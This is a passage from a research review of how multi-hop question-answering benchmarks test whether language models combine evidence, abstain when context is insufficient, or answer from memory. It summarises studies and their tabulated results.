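On the three standard datasets, the models scored well below a reader that always takes the shortcut, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The models must often have given the same answer even after the evidence containing it was removed.

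For HotpotQA, with two removals per question, a BNR of 16.6% means about 33 lost answers for every 100 questions that a model got right. Those losses affect at most 33 questions, so the model kept its answer after both removals on at least 67.

The comparison assumes that exactly one supporting paragraph contains the answer, which isn't always true. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) checked 700 HotpotQA questions and found the answer's words in exactly one supporting paragraph for 502 of them. Of all the supporting paragraphs, 58% contained the answer, which implies that about 155 questions had it in both and about 43, such as yes/no questions, had it in neither. Even if the one-paragraph reader never lost an answer on those 198 questions, its BNR would be 36%, still more than twice what the models scored.

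It also assumes that the researcher removes the whole answer paragraph. Tao and colleagues did this for MuSiQue, but for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA they removed only the sentences that the dataset marks as supporting. A remaining sentence could repeat the answer or make it easier to guess, which may partly explain why BNR was lower on those two datasets. The MuSiQue result is therefore more convincing, although its gap is smaller.

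A model that still answers correctly without the answer paragraph has remembered the answer, guessed it or found the evidence elsewhere in the context. Memory probably explains much of this, since HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA draw on Wikipedia, which language models also train on. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models reason internally, describes models that store a direct link between the first entity in a question and the final answer. Such a model may not need either supporting paragraph.

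The 48.9% on Plausible Distractors could mean that the models read only one paragraph, or that they need both facts for half of their right answers and remember the other half. Either kind of model would score 50%, almost exactly the observed result. Separate results for each removal would distinguish the two explanations, but Tao and colleagues' results combine the removals. A model that reads only one paragraph would keep all its right answers without the linking fact and lose them all without the answer fact, while the second kind would lose half in each case.

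### Removing a chosen hop

Two studies from 2025 do separate them. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) removed only the paragraph for the first hop of MuSiQue questions. They also asked the model the first-hop question with no context, to check whether it already knew the fact. For the question about Namibia, this would mean hiding the paragraph that identifies the first president and separately asking the model who he was.

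They did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and Flan-T5 XL, an older kind of model with 3 billion. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions before and after the removal:

| Model | First hop unknown | First hop known |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer only | 26.0% → 20.8% | 33.6% → 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, writes out its reasoning | 40.3% → 14.8% | 40.2% → 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on MuSiQue | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.5% → 52.2% |
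| Flan-T5 XL | 53.8% → 39.1% | 51.1% → 46.8% |

Accuracy fell much less when the model could state the missing fact when asked directly, so models probably answered some questions by recalling the fact. But the model trained on MuSiQue kept more than half of its accuracy even on questions whose first hop it couldn't state, presumably because it could find the answer in the other paragraph. Some models may also have learned the fact but failed to produce it when asked directly.

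Removing the first paragraph reduced accuracy much more when the model wrote out its reasoning. On questions where Qwen couldn't answer the first hop without the paragraph, it lost 63% of its accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 20% when it gave only the answer. A model that has to state the intermediate answer may be more likely to go wrong when the paragraph containing it is missing. Tao and colleagues' instructions asked only for the answer, so their figures for the standard datasets call for caution.

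For longer questions, removing the first hop made little difference in most set-ups. The trained Qwen's score fell from 57.7% to 54.4% on three-hop questions whose first hop it didn't know, and rose from 56.2% to 57.2% on four-hop ones. Something like this follows from Trivedi and colleagues' argument about MuSiQue, because skipping a hop saves more work in a longer chain.

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses invented facts so that models cannot answer from memory. The language model GPT-4o invented 15 series of events, with fictional people and organisations, and wrote news articles about them. Each multi-hop question joins two facts through a fictional bridge entity. For example, one article says that a blogger published an investigation under the hashtag #SourcingScandal, and another says what she later questioned about a certification program. The question describes her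 only as the author of the investigation.

Glockner and colleagues tested seven models on questions with seven options, one of which was that the question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed the articles with the bridge fact, 70% to 91% of the models' errors were the answer that would have been right with all the evidence. When they removed the answer fact instead, most errors were options that would have been wrong even with all the evidence. Only the answer fact mattered much, as one would expect of models taking the shortcut.

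Models may still be guessing some of these answers from the options. GPT-4 Turbo, given no articles, correctly answered 53.6% of a sample of multi-hop questions with four options, compared with 25% expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues and suspected that the model benefited from text written by a closely related model.

### Studies in which the evidence matters more

Removing evidence lowered accuracy more in a test on long PDFs with charts and tables. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) reports that removing one required page cut accuracy on the MMLongBench-Doc question set from 39.2% to 18.5% or 15.9%, depending on the page. Accuracy fell by more than half, compared with about a quarter on MuSiQue in Tao and colleagues' audit.

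A model is less likely to remember a figure from a company report than the birthplace of a famous singer, which may explain much of the difference. But these documents can also repeat a fact, so a model that needs it may still answer after one copy is removed. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that 19.5% of the questions they examined in MMLongBench-Doc had a needed fact stated somewhere other than the marked place. For example, a chart might show that 92% of voters noticed more mudslinging than in past elections, while a sentence on another page gives the same number.

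Four models were tested to see whether they still answered correctly when the supporting fact was masked at its marked place in the text. When the fact appeared nowhere else, the models still gave 11% to 33% of their right answers. When there was another copy, they still gave 76% to 94%, and masking every copy reduced this to between 20% and 53%. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions with copies, so these figures are rough, but the effect is large for all four.

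Yuan and colleagues distinguish needing a passage from needing the fact it states, which can be tested only by removing every copy of that fact. BNR measures the need for a passage. Copies in other paragraphs are rare in HotpotQA, so they probably matter little there. Copies within the same paragraph could matter more, since Tao and colleagues left the paragraph's unmarked sentences in place.

Two results on MuSiQue also seem to conflict. Lei and Liu's models repeated a right answer only about a fifth of the time in the dataset's unanswerable contexts, while the models in Tao and colleagues' audit still gave about three quarters of their right answers. How the evidence was removed helps explain the difference, because the unanswerable contexts often lack more than one supporting fact. Lei and Liu's models were also small, so they had probably memorized fewer facts.

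*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that without any documents, accuracy on MuSiQue fell almost to zero and most models replied "Unanswerable". This seems to be evidence against models answering from memory, but it doesn't show that they knew none of the facts. A model might have declined because it had no documents, or it might have known the fact for one hop but not the other. Removing only one paragraph and asking for an answer gives such a model more opportunity to use what it knows.

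Research on fact-checking offers more direct evidence that models fall back on memory. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026), models often kept the same verdict on a claim after the researchers removed the evidence for it. As more evidence was removed over several rounds, the models' internal states became more like their states when judging the claim without any documents. Some verdicts would stay the same by chance because there are only a few possible verdicts, but chance wouldn't explain the shift in internal states.

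### What BNR and DiRe can each detect

For a two-hop question, BNR and the DiRe probe use the same two partial contexts, but BNR averages over them, while the probe keeps only the more confident answer. The table assumes that every reader is right with the full context and more confident in a right answer than in a guess:

| Reader | BNR | Joint reasoning, according to DiRe |
|---|---|---|
| Joins both facts and remembers neither | 100% | Yes |
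| Uses only the answer paragraph | 50% | No |
| Remembers the linking fact and joins it to the answer paragraph | 50% | No |
| Remembers the whole answer | 0% | No |
| Checks for both paragraphs but never joins them | 100% | Yes |
| Skips the authorship fact in the three-hop *Salt Road* question | 67% | No |

BNR shows what share of the facts a model needed, while DiRe shows only whether it needed all of them. DiRe is therefore stricter about shortcuts, but it can't distinguish a model that skips one of four facts from one that remembers the whole answer. Neither test shows whether a model remembered a linking fact or skipped it.

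BNR is also easier to use with commercial models because it doesn't require a confidence for each answer. It takes four runs for a four-fact question, compared with 14 for DiRe. Little information is lost with fewer runs, because DiRe has a split that separates each fact from all the others, and a model that can answer without one of the facts should normally be detected on that fact's split. A researcher can approximate DiRe's result from the BNR runs by counting the questions on which the model loses the answer in every removal.

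On HotpotQA, the share of right answers that needed both marked facts can't be higher than BNR, so it is at most 16.6% for the current models. In 2020, Trivedi and colleagues attributed about 24% of XLNet's score to joint reasoning. Newer models probably remember far more of Wikipedia, and remembering a fact lowers a model's result on both tests, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they are worse at joining facts.

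### Random deletions in long documents

Many benchmarks with questions about long documents don't mark supporting facts, so BNR can't be computed for them directly. Tao and colleagues tried deleting text at random instead. They took 100 questions from each of three such benchmarks, LongBench v2, NarrativeQA and LongBookQA, and made three versions of each document. Each version had one continuous fifth of the text removed, chosen at random.

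Accuracy fell by only 1.9 to 2.7 points on average. If each answer depended on one place in the document, each deletion would remove that place 20% of the time, and the chance that an answer survived all three deletions would be 0.8³ = 51.2%. On LongBench v2, the actual share of answers that survived all three was 75.3% for DeepSeek, 81.7% for Gemini and 75.4% for Qwen.

LongBench v2 has four options per question, so guessing explains some of the difference. If a model that lost its evidence guessed correctly a quarter of the time, it would still answer correctly after each deletion with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and after all three deletions with probability 61.4%. All three models did better than that. For a question that needed two facts far apart in the document, the expected share would be much lower than for one fact, at 0.6³ = 21.6% without guessing. Many of these questions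 therefore seem not to depend on any one part of the document, either because the text repeats the evidence or because the model can answer without it.

The small fall in accuracy also hides larger changes in both directions. On LongBench v2, a deletion turned a right answer wrong 8.0% to 12.8% of the time, but wrong answers that became right offset 3.7 to 6.7 points of the loss.

On a fourth benchmark, Loong, the same procedure lowered scores by 17 to 22 points. Loong's questions draw on several documents, so a random deletion may be more likely to remove something the model needs. But without marked facts, the researchers can't tell which answers changed because the model lost necessary evidence.

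## Do current language models say when the context is insufficient?

Many language models give a definite answer even when a supporting fact is missing, although they decline far more often when strongly instructed to. Researchers have to measure whether a model says the context is insufficient separately from whether it still answers correctly, because it can answer wrongly without mentioning the gap, or answer correctly while saying that the text doesn't support the answer.

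Take the question about which country became independent in the year the cold war began. Suppose a researcher removes the fact that dates the cold war, then asks the model for its answer and for a verdict on whether the text is sufficient. There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer | Verdict | Likely explanation | Effect on BNR | Sufficiency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Sufficient | A shortcut, or a memory that the model treats as evidence | Lowers it | Wrong |
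| India | Insufficient | A memory or a guess, but the model noticed the gap | Lowers it | Right |
| Another country | Sufficient | A distractor took the place of the missing fact | Raises it | Wrong |
| Another country, or none | Insufficient | The model noticed the gap and couldn't fill it | Raises it | Right |

BNR and the sufficiency label conflict on two of these outcomes. A model that names India but reports that the cold war's date is missing may be good at joining facts and also know some history, yet BNR counts its answer as having survived the removal. A model that names the wrong country and calls the text sufficient gets a higher BNR, although it never reported that anything was missing. It may have mistaken the war that began in 1950 for the cold war. Even that isn't necessarily disconnected reasoning, because the model could then have looked for a country that became independent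 in 1950, which would mean it tried to join two facts but started from the wrong one.

If no other paragraph dates the cold war, the clearest sign that a model skipped a hop is that it answers "India" and labels the text sufficient. A model that reasons jointly should give no answer and report that information is missing. However, a model that checks for each fact separately would do the same, as would one that declines every question.

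Few studies record both a model's answer and its judgment of whether the context is sufficient. Tao and colleagues, for example, collected only answers, so their audit can't show how often a model detected that information was missing.

### How researchers obtain a verdict

One method is to have the model report in a separate output field whether the context is sufficient. Under the MuSiQue prompt in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, the model must answer only from 18 documents and return two fields. It should set "is_answerable" to false if the documents lack the answer. Otherwise, it should set that field to true and write the answer under "answer_content". The prompt doesn't request a best guess when "is_answerable" is false. With that addition, the format could capture all four outcomes.

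The same prompt describes the documents as covering the answer. This was accurate in the main experiments, where both supporting documents were always present. Reusing this wording with partial contexts would mislead the model about whether the documents are sufficient, which is the judgment being tested.

A researcher can instead ask a model only whether the context is sufficient, yes or no. Joren and colleagues did this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. The model may not supply missing links. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, a text that says only that his mother was born in New York is insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

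The prompt has the model list the smaller questions it needs to settle, answer them, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. Gemini agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult questions when the prompt included one worked example, and on 87% when it didn't.

The third method is to let the model reply freely and classify the reply afterwards. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the classification. The researchers instructed it to count caveats and requests for clarification as abstentions, as well as "I don't know". Its classifications matched those of human annotators 88% of the time, and it missed 17% of the abstentions. Its input also included a label for whether the tested model should have abstained, which could have biased its classifications in doubtful cases.

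These methods can give very different results for the same model. Gemini 1.5 Pro's precision and recall as a rater imply that it correctly identified about 92% of the insufficient contexts among the 115. When Joren and colleagues had it answer what appear to be the same questions, it abstained on only half of those with insufficient context. The answering prompt instructed it to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", and didn't mention declining. Rating is also easier, because the prompt raises the possibility of a gap and explains how to look for one. Still, Gemini could evidently detect many gaps that it didn't report when answering.

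### How often models answer anyway

Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on these hand-labelled questions, some of which need one fact and some several. Of the contexts, 63 were sufficient and 52 were not:

| Model | Insufficient: right answer | Insufficient: abstains | Insufficient: wrong answer | Sufficient: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 1.6% |
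| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 3.2% |

With so few questions, a difference of several points between models means little. But every model abstained much more often when the context was insufficient, so all of them responded to the missing evidence to some extent.

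For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, Joren and colleagues used Gemini's verdicts instead of human labels, on 500 questions from each. They found that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained when the context was insufficient, especially on multi-hop questions. Many of their answers were also right:

| Right answers | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient | MuSiQue, sufficient | MuSiQue, insufficient |
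|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.5% | 49.4% | 83.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 59.5% | 83.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.7% | 38.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64.1% | 37.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% |

The MuSiQue columns are hard to interpret. Gemini labelled 55.4% of the contexts insufficient, but they came from MuSiQue's answerable questions and had all 20 paragraphs, which should include every supporting fact. Trivedi and colleagues checked the dataset's labels by hand and mostly confirmed them. Gemini was therefore probably too strict when an answer required a chain of facts, and its 93% accuracy was measured on other datasets. If so, most of the "insufficient" MuSiQue contexts were complete, and a model that answered from them was not making a false claim.

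The HotpotQA figures are more informative because Joren and colleagues replaced the usual ten paragraphs with five passages from a Wikipedia search, which can easily miss one of the two facts. But the sufficient and insufficient contexts belong to different questions, so part of the difference in accuracy could come from the questions.

### Permission to abstain

Newer models also answer questions when the context is insufficient if nothing encourages them to decline. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open Qwen model on university-level science questions with images. They made about half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking the relevant part of the image or rewriting the question to ask for something the image didn't show. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained a listed phrase such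 as "I don't know".

Under the standard instructions, the models were free to abstain, but nothing prompted them to. A stronger version pressed them to abstain when unsure and spelled out consequences for wrong answers:

| Model | Right on answerable questions, standard → strong | Abstains on unanswerable questions, standard → strong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% → 59.7% | 1.2% → 41.7% |
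| GPT-5 | 68.3% → 61.8% | 4.9% → 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | 50.0% → 47.3% | 4.0% → 18.2% |

A researcher who used only the standard instructions would conclude that Claude almost never notices missing evidence. With the stronger instructions, Claude abstained on two in five of the unanswerable questions and lost only one point on the answerable ones. These aren't multi-hop questions, but the effect is large enough to cast doubt on any removal test that infers what a model noticed from its answers to a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining.

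Kirichenko and colleagues saw a similar effect with text when they added general instructions, including one to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more on unanswerable questions, and the share of abstentions that were mistaken did not rise significantly.

Models don't always abstain when they are allowed to. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on multi-hop questions with a fact replaced, and it rarely abstained even though the instructions explicitly allowed "I don't know". That test comes closest to removing one hop from a current model's context, but Qwen3.6-27B is an open model, not one of the strongest commercial systems.

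A fact-checking model may cite a sentence that doesn't support its verdict, so a citation alone doesn't show that the model found sufficient evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, a model could label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. When the researchers removed the sentence that Llama 3 8B had cited to support the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the model kept its verdict and cited an unrelated sentence instead. Keeping a verdict after such a removal is sometimes legitimate, because another sentence may also support the claim.

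Whether models abstain also depends on the kind of gap. Madhusudhan and colleagues found that models abstained when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to work around evidence that was degraded or contradictory. A multi-hop context with one fact removed may be closer to the second case, since it still contains most of the evidence and its distractors can seem to supply the missing fact.

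### The effect of training

AbstentionBench has the most evidence on how training affects abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others, including MuSiQue's unanswerable versions and the medical questions in MediQ, lack necessary context. For MediQ, the researchers removed all information about the patient.

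On MediQ, the models almost never abstained. They abstained much more often on school mathematics problems with everything before the final question deleted, with OpenAI's o1 doing so 95% of the time. MediQ is multiple-choice and the mathematics set isn't, so a list of options may lead a model to pick one. On two multiple-choice sets made by the same kind of deletion, o1 abstained 70% and 78% of the time.

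Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, which developers had trained to write out long chains of reasoning, with the models they came from. These are averages over all the datasets:

| Original model → reasoning model | Accuracy | Abstains when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |

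Abstention fell by 28 and 20 points, while accuracy rose slightly. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on several mathematics and science datasets, but no more likely to abstain, and sometimes less likely. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards confident, definite answers.

Part of the fall could come from the set-up. The researchers ended each chain of reasoning and, for s1.1, added the words "Final Answer:" before the reply, which does little to encourage a model to say "I don't know". The result also doesn't hold for every reasoning model, since o1 abstained 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o's 69%. Among the newer models in Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B abstained over three times as often as Qwen3.6-27B, although both wrote out their reasoning.

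A model's reasoning often contains doubts that its final answer leaves out. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed their judge the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. These findings, together with Gemini's better performance as a rater, make a definite answer weaker evidence of disconnected reasoning. Even if a model that needs both facts naturally notices when one is missing, as Trivedi and colleagues argued, it can still answer.

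Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data doesn't reliably teach a model to abstain. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from each dataset, replacing the answer with "I don't know" for a fifth of them, all with contexts the rater had labelled insufficient. The model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2% on MuSiQue and from 9.2% to 2.0% on HotpotQA. The rater's mistakes could explain some of the drop on MuSiQue. Sato and colleagues had much more success when they trained a model on the same question with and without enough evidence, which teaches it the difference.

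### Why an abstention rate is not enough

A model that declines every question has a perfect abstention rate on insufficient contexts. Researchers therefore also need to know how often a model declines or answers wrongly when the context is sufficient.

The systems that abstain most can get far fewer answerable questions right. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a second agent that checked Claude's answer and could replace it with "I don't know". Under the standard instructions, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 1.2% to 82.9%, but right answers on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. No system they tested, with or without extra agents, exceeded 65% on both measures.

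Models prompted to abstain may withhold good answers as well as bad ones. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which led to 272 new abstentions on questions that the reports did answer. The models' earlier answers to those questions had averaged 0.70 F1, compared with 0.75 for the questions they continued to answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The example seems to have made the models more reluctant to answer in general, without making them better at recognising which questions to decline.

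Reporting both rates narrows down the grouped score but doesn't determine it. Suppose a model abstains on a share *a* of the insufficient versions and answers a share *b* of the sufficient versions correctly, with one of each per question. The share of pairs it passes must be between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

If all we know is that a model abstains on 90% of the insufficient versions, its grouped score could be anything from 0 to 90%. If it also answers 80% of the sufficient versions correctly, the score must be between 70% and 80%. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5-9B answered 84.0% of the sufficient versions correctly and abstained on 67.8% of the insufficient ones, so its grouped score had to be between 51.8% and 67.8%. It was 55.3%, near the bottom of that range.

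Some benchmarks can't provide a grouped score. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) notes that many tests of abstention use unanswerable questions with no answerable counterpart. Its own puzzles come in pairs that differ by one deleted example. AbstentionBench includes some matched versions but scores each one separately.

Sato and colleagues' results show how misleading the abstention rate can be. The table compares it with flip accuracy, their score for starting to answer at the right level of evidence, for the same small model trained in four ways:

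| Training | Abstains on insufficient contexts | Prefers answering when evidence is just sufficient | Flip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Decides whether it is sure, then answers | 90.4% | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Can produce a rejection marker | 92.5% | 93.0% | 78.1% |
| Penalty for switching at the wrong level | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.7% |

The three methods that teach abstention differ by only 3 points on insufficient contexts, yet one has about half the flip accuracy of the others because it often fails to start answering once the evidence is sufficient. This difference appeared only when Sato and colleagues tested the sufficient version of the same questions. On a separate set of ordinary answerable questions, all three methods wrongly abstained at nearly the same rate, between 23.4% and 24.7%.

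## How can a test tell reading from remembering?

A model that still answers correctly after a researcher removes a supporting fact may have remembered that fact. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* uses an example from MuSiQue, a question about which county Lloyd Dane's birthplace is in. One supporting paragraph describes Dane as a racing driver from Eldon, Missouri, and the other places Eldon in Miller County. If the second paragraph is removed, a model can still read "Eldon" in the first and recall which county the town is in. This is still joint reasoning, because the model uses the fact it read to determine which fact to recall.

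A model could also have learned to associate Lloyd Dane directly with Miller County and answer without using Eldon. A removal test counts this shortcut the same way as joining the facts correctly, which is unfair to a model that does join them. Trivedi and colleagues conceded this about the DiRe probe.

### Taking away every document

The simplest control is to ask the question with no documents, so that any right answer must come from memory or a guess. A high score is strong evidence of memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of language models that search the web, tested six models on BrowseComp, whose questions are meant to require long searches. Without search tools, and told to use only what they knew, the models answered 20% to 45% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

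A low score is harder to interpret. *NOVELHOPQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about 83 public-domain novels. Seven models were given some of these questions without any text, and they answered 4% to 7% of the one-hop questions correctly and 1% to 2% of the four-hop ones. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the questions test reading, not recall. However, one example in the paper is "What object did she find in the attic that launched her quest?" It doesn't identify the book, so even someone who had memorized all 83 novels couldn't answer it.

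Scores also fall on questions with more hops for a reason unrelated to how well the model knows each fact. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models without context on MuSiQue questions and on single-fact questions from another dataset. Every model scored above zero F1, and scores generally fell as the number of hops rose. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that multi-hop questions are less affected by what models have already seen in training.

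A run without documents underestimates how much memory can help in a removal test, especially when questions have many hops. Suppose a model has memorized each fact with probability 0.6, independently of the others. It has memorized both facts of a two-hop question 36% of the time and all four facts of a four-hop question only 13% of the time. If a researcher removes one paragraph, the model needs only one fact from memory and has it 60% of the time, however many hops the question has.

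The documents that remain can also interfere with memory. In another experiment, *LiveBrowseComp* gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the answer. On average, they got 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without the tool. One model, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The models may have taken wrong answers from misleading documents, or abandoned a correct guess because they found nothing to confirm it. A researcher can't estimate the effect of memory by subtracting the score without documents from the score with a partial context, because the result for these models would be negative.

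### Asking for each fact separately

A more precise control is to ask the model for the missing fact directly, again without giving it any text. For the Dane question, a researcher would ask where Lloyd Dane was born and, separately, which county Eldon is in.

Huang and colleagues tested the Qwen model trained on MuSiQue on two-hop questions after removing the first paragraph. The model kept about 91% of its accuracy when it knew the missing fact and about 57% when it didn't. The 57% measures how often the model could manage with neither the paragraph nor a fact it could state. The 34-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much knowing the fact helped, because facts that a model knows tend to involve famous people and places, and questions about them may be easier in other ways.

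Combining these checks with removals separates more of the possible explanations. The table shows some patterns a model could produce on the Dane question. In the "neither" column, both supporting paragraphs are removed but the distractors remain. In every row, the model answers correctly when given the full context.

| Without Dane paragraph | Without Eldon paragraph | Neither | Knows Dane's birthplace | Knows Eldon's county | What the pattern supports |
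|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No | No | The model needed both paragraphs, as joint reasoning predicts |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | Yes | It needed both paragraphs despite knowing both facts, so it relied on the text |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | No | No | It skipped the first hop, probably by using a cue |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Yes | No | It remembered the birthplace and joined it to the text, or it used a cue |
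| Wrong | Right | Wrong | No | Yes | It read the birthplace and joined it to a remembered county |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Yes | Yes | It could replace either fact from memory, but did not replace both |
| Right | Right | Right | Yes | Yes | It joined two remembered facts, or remembered the answer directly |
| Right | Right | Right | No | No | It remembered the answer directly, found other evidence or guessed |

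The fifth row is good evidence that a model combined what it remembered with what it read. Removing the Eldon paragraph should remove the words "Miller County" from the context, so the model is unlikely to have found them by following a cue. The model also fails without the paragraph about Dane, so it evidently used that paragraph. Yet its BNR on this question is only 50%.

The fourth row remains ambiguous because a model that knows where Dane was born might still ignore that knowledge and pick the only county in the context. Lucky guesses can also produce any of these patterns on a single question, so a researcher would have to count how often each pattern occurs over many questions.

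### Joining two remembered facts

If a model knows both facts and answers correctly without either paragraph, it may have combined the facts from memory or learned the answer as a single association. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues introduced a dataset called SOCRATES to try to separate these possibilities.

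The questions in SOCRATES come with no context. Suppose the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But many texts mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could produce the answer without identifying the year. To prevent such shortcuts, SOCRATES leaves out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text, along with questions whose answers are easy to guess.

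The researchers then measured how often a model that knew both facts also answered the two-hop question without writing out any steps. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. They did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Models can combine remembered facts without writing out steps, but how often they succeed depends heavily on the kind of fact. The question about which country became independent in the year the cold war began has a year as its bridge, so a model that answered it immediately from memory would more likely have used a direct association than worked through 1947.

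Research on models' internal states supports the distinction. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which models formed an internal representation of the bridge entity when they combined two facts, but not on questions open to shortcuts. Removing the direct associations cut performance by nearly a factor of three. The survey also describes work on editing facts stored in a model. If a researcher changes Dane's stored birthplace, the model's answer about the county should change too. Such edits often failed to carry over to multi-hop answers because some neurons linked the first entity directly to the last.

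### Facts the model cannot know

A test can also use facts that no model could have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. It also excludes widely reported events, which developers might add to a model soon after they happen.

Without search tools, every model scored below 2%, compared with 20% to 44% on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. With search, the models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People searching the web solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp ones, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop.

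However, only one clue in each question has to be recent. One question starts from a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026 and asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool (2020). A model might remember the older flaw and need to look up only the new one. Recent questions thus prevent a model from answering the whole chain from memory, but it may still remember one hop. A removal test would therefore have to remove a recent fact. The questions also stop working as a control once newer models have trained on the same events.

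Invented facts don't have the second problem unless the dataset itself enters the training data. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* tested five small open models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on multiple-choice questions from NeoQA, whose news events are fictional. When given no articles, four of the six set-ups chose "Unanswerable" every time. Qwen2.5-7B chose it for only 61% of the questions and picked the right answer for 15%. It couldn't have remembered those answers, so it must have guessed them or used clues in the options. Researchers who use invented facts therefore still have to allow for guessing.

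A researcher can also replace the names in real questions. Tao and colleagues tried this on 73 MuSiQue questions, as one step in building their own benchmark. They invented new names for the entities and split some facts into two statements that a reader has to combine. Average accuracy with the full context fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 93.0%, but BNR rose from 23.3% to 57.9%.

A system that reads only the paragraph with the answer would have a BNR of about 41% on these 73 questions. The models were well below that with the original names and well above it with the new ones. This suggests that memory had hidden a good deal of their dependence on the text. Some of the increase may come from splitting the facts, which could make an answer harder to find by matching words. The models still gave the right answer after 42% of the removals. Memory of the original entities can't explain that,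 so the models were probably using cues in the remaining text.

### Passages that contradict what the model knows

A researcher can also edit the text to contradict what the model remembers, rather than keep memory out of the test as the controls so far do. For example, she could rewrite the Eldon paragraph to place the town in the invented Marlow County. A model that answers "Marlow County" has used the text, while one that answers "Miller County" has probably used its memory.

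This edit doesn't test joint reasoning, though, because a model that just looks for a county would also answer "Marlow County". A better edit would change the first hop by rewriting the Dane paragraph to say that he came from another Missouri town, and including a paragraph that gives that town's county. Then a model has to use the new birthplace to choose between the two towns. If it relies on a direct association between Dane and Miller County, its answer won't change.

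This method assumes that a model accepts what it reads. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) reported that language models replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from the supplied text more than 60% of the time. A model that keeps its original answer may still have read the altered passage and rejected it as false. Invented names avoid this problem because the model has no remembered answer that conflicts with the text.

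### Two results on MuSiQue that seem to conflict

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much models remember of the facts behind MuSiQue. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, accuracy fell almost to zero when the researchers removed the documents. In the audit by Tao and colleagues, it stayed at about 65% when they removed one supporting paragraph. The experiments differed in almost every other respect too:

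| | *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What was removed | Every document | One supporting paragraph |
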